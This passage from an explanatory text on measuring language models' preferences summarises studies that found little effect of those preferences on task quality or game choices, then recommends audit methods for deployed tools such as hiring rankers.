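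The models' preferences hardly affected how well they worked. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did better for recipients they preferred, by less than one percentage point. One showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear effect. No model showed a significant difference on longer tasks with tools, but the test was too small to detect subtle effects.

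*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) likewise found no clear effect of models' rankings on the quality of their writing. Seven models' choices between outcomes fit a single ranking well, much as in *Utility Engineering*. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund an outcome they had ranked either high or low. Judges who couldn't see the outcome preferred the text written for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). When the prompt instead urged the model to do its best, the text written with that urging won 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect a difference in quality.

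This rules out a large average incentive effect in these tasks, but it doesn't make the rankings meaningless. A professional translator may care much more about one charity than another and still translate equally well for both.

Stated preferences can also fail to predict choices in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions and used them to predict the last round of several games, where no later moves matter. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would earn.

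### Choosing evidence for a purpose

To predict a model's conduct, a researcher should observe decisions as similar as possible to the ones that matter, fit preference weights to some of them, and test the weights on the rest. A stated ranking can be enough to predict the model's advice about the same alternatives, but there is little reason to expect it to predict how much effort the model will make.

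An audit of a deployed tool should randomise the inputs and keep the tool's own prompt and output format. If a hiring tool shows clients a ranked list, the audit should use ranked lists too, even if many candidates are nearly tied, because the order affects who gets hired. Asking the model whether it treats candidates equally can't replace this test.

Answers to abstract questions are the right evidence of a model's stated values, which matter to people who ask it for moral guidance. The open format is better for this purpose, and the share of "equal" and "it depends" answers is part of the result.
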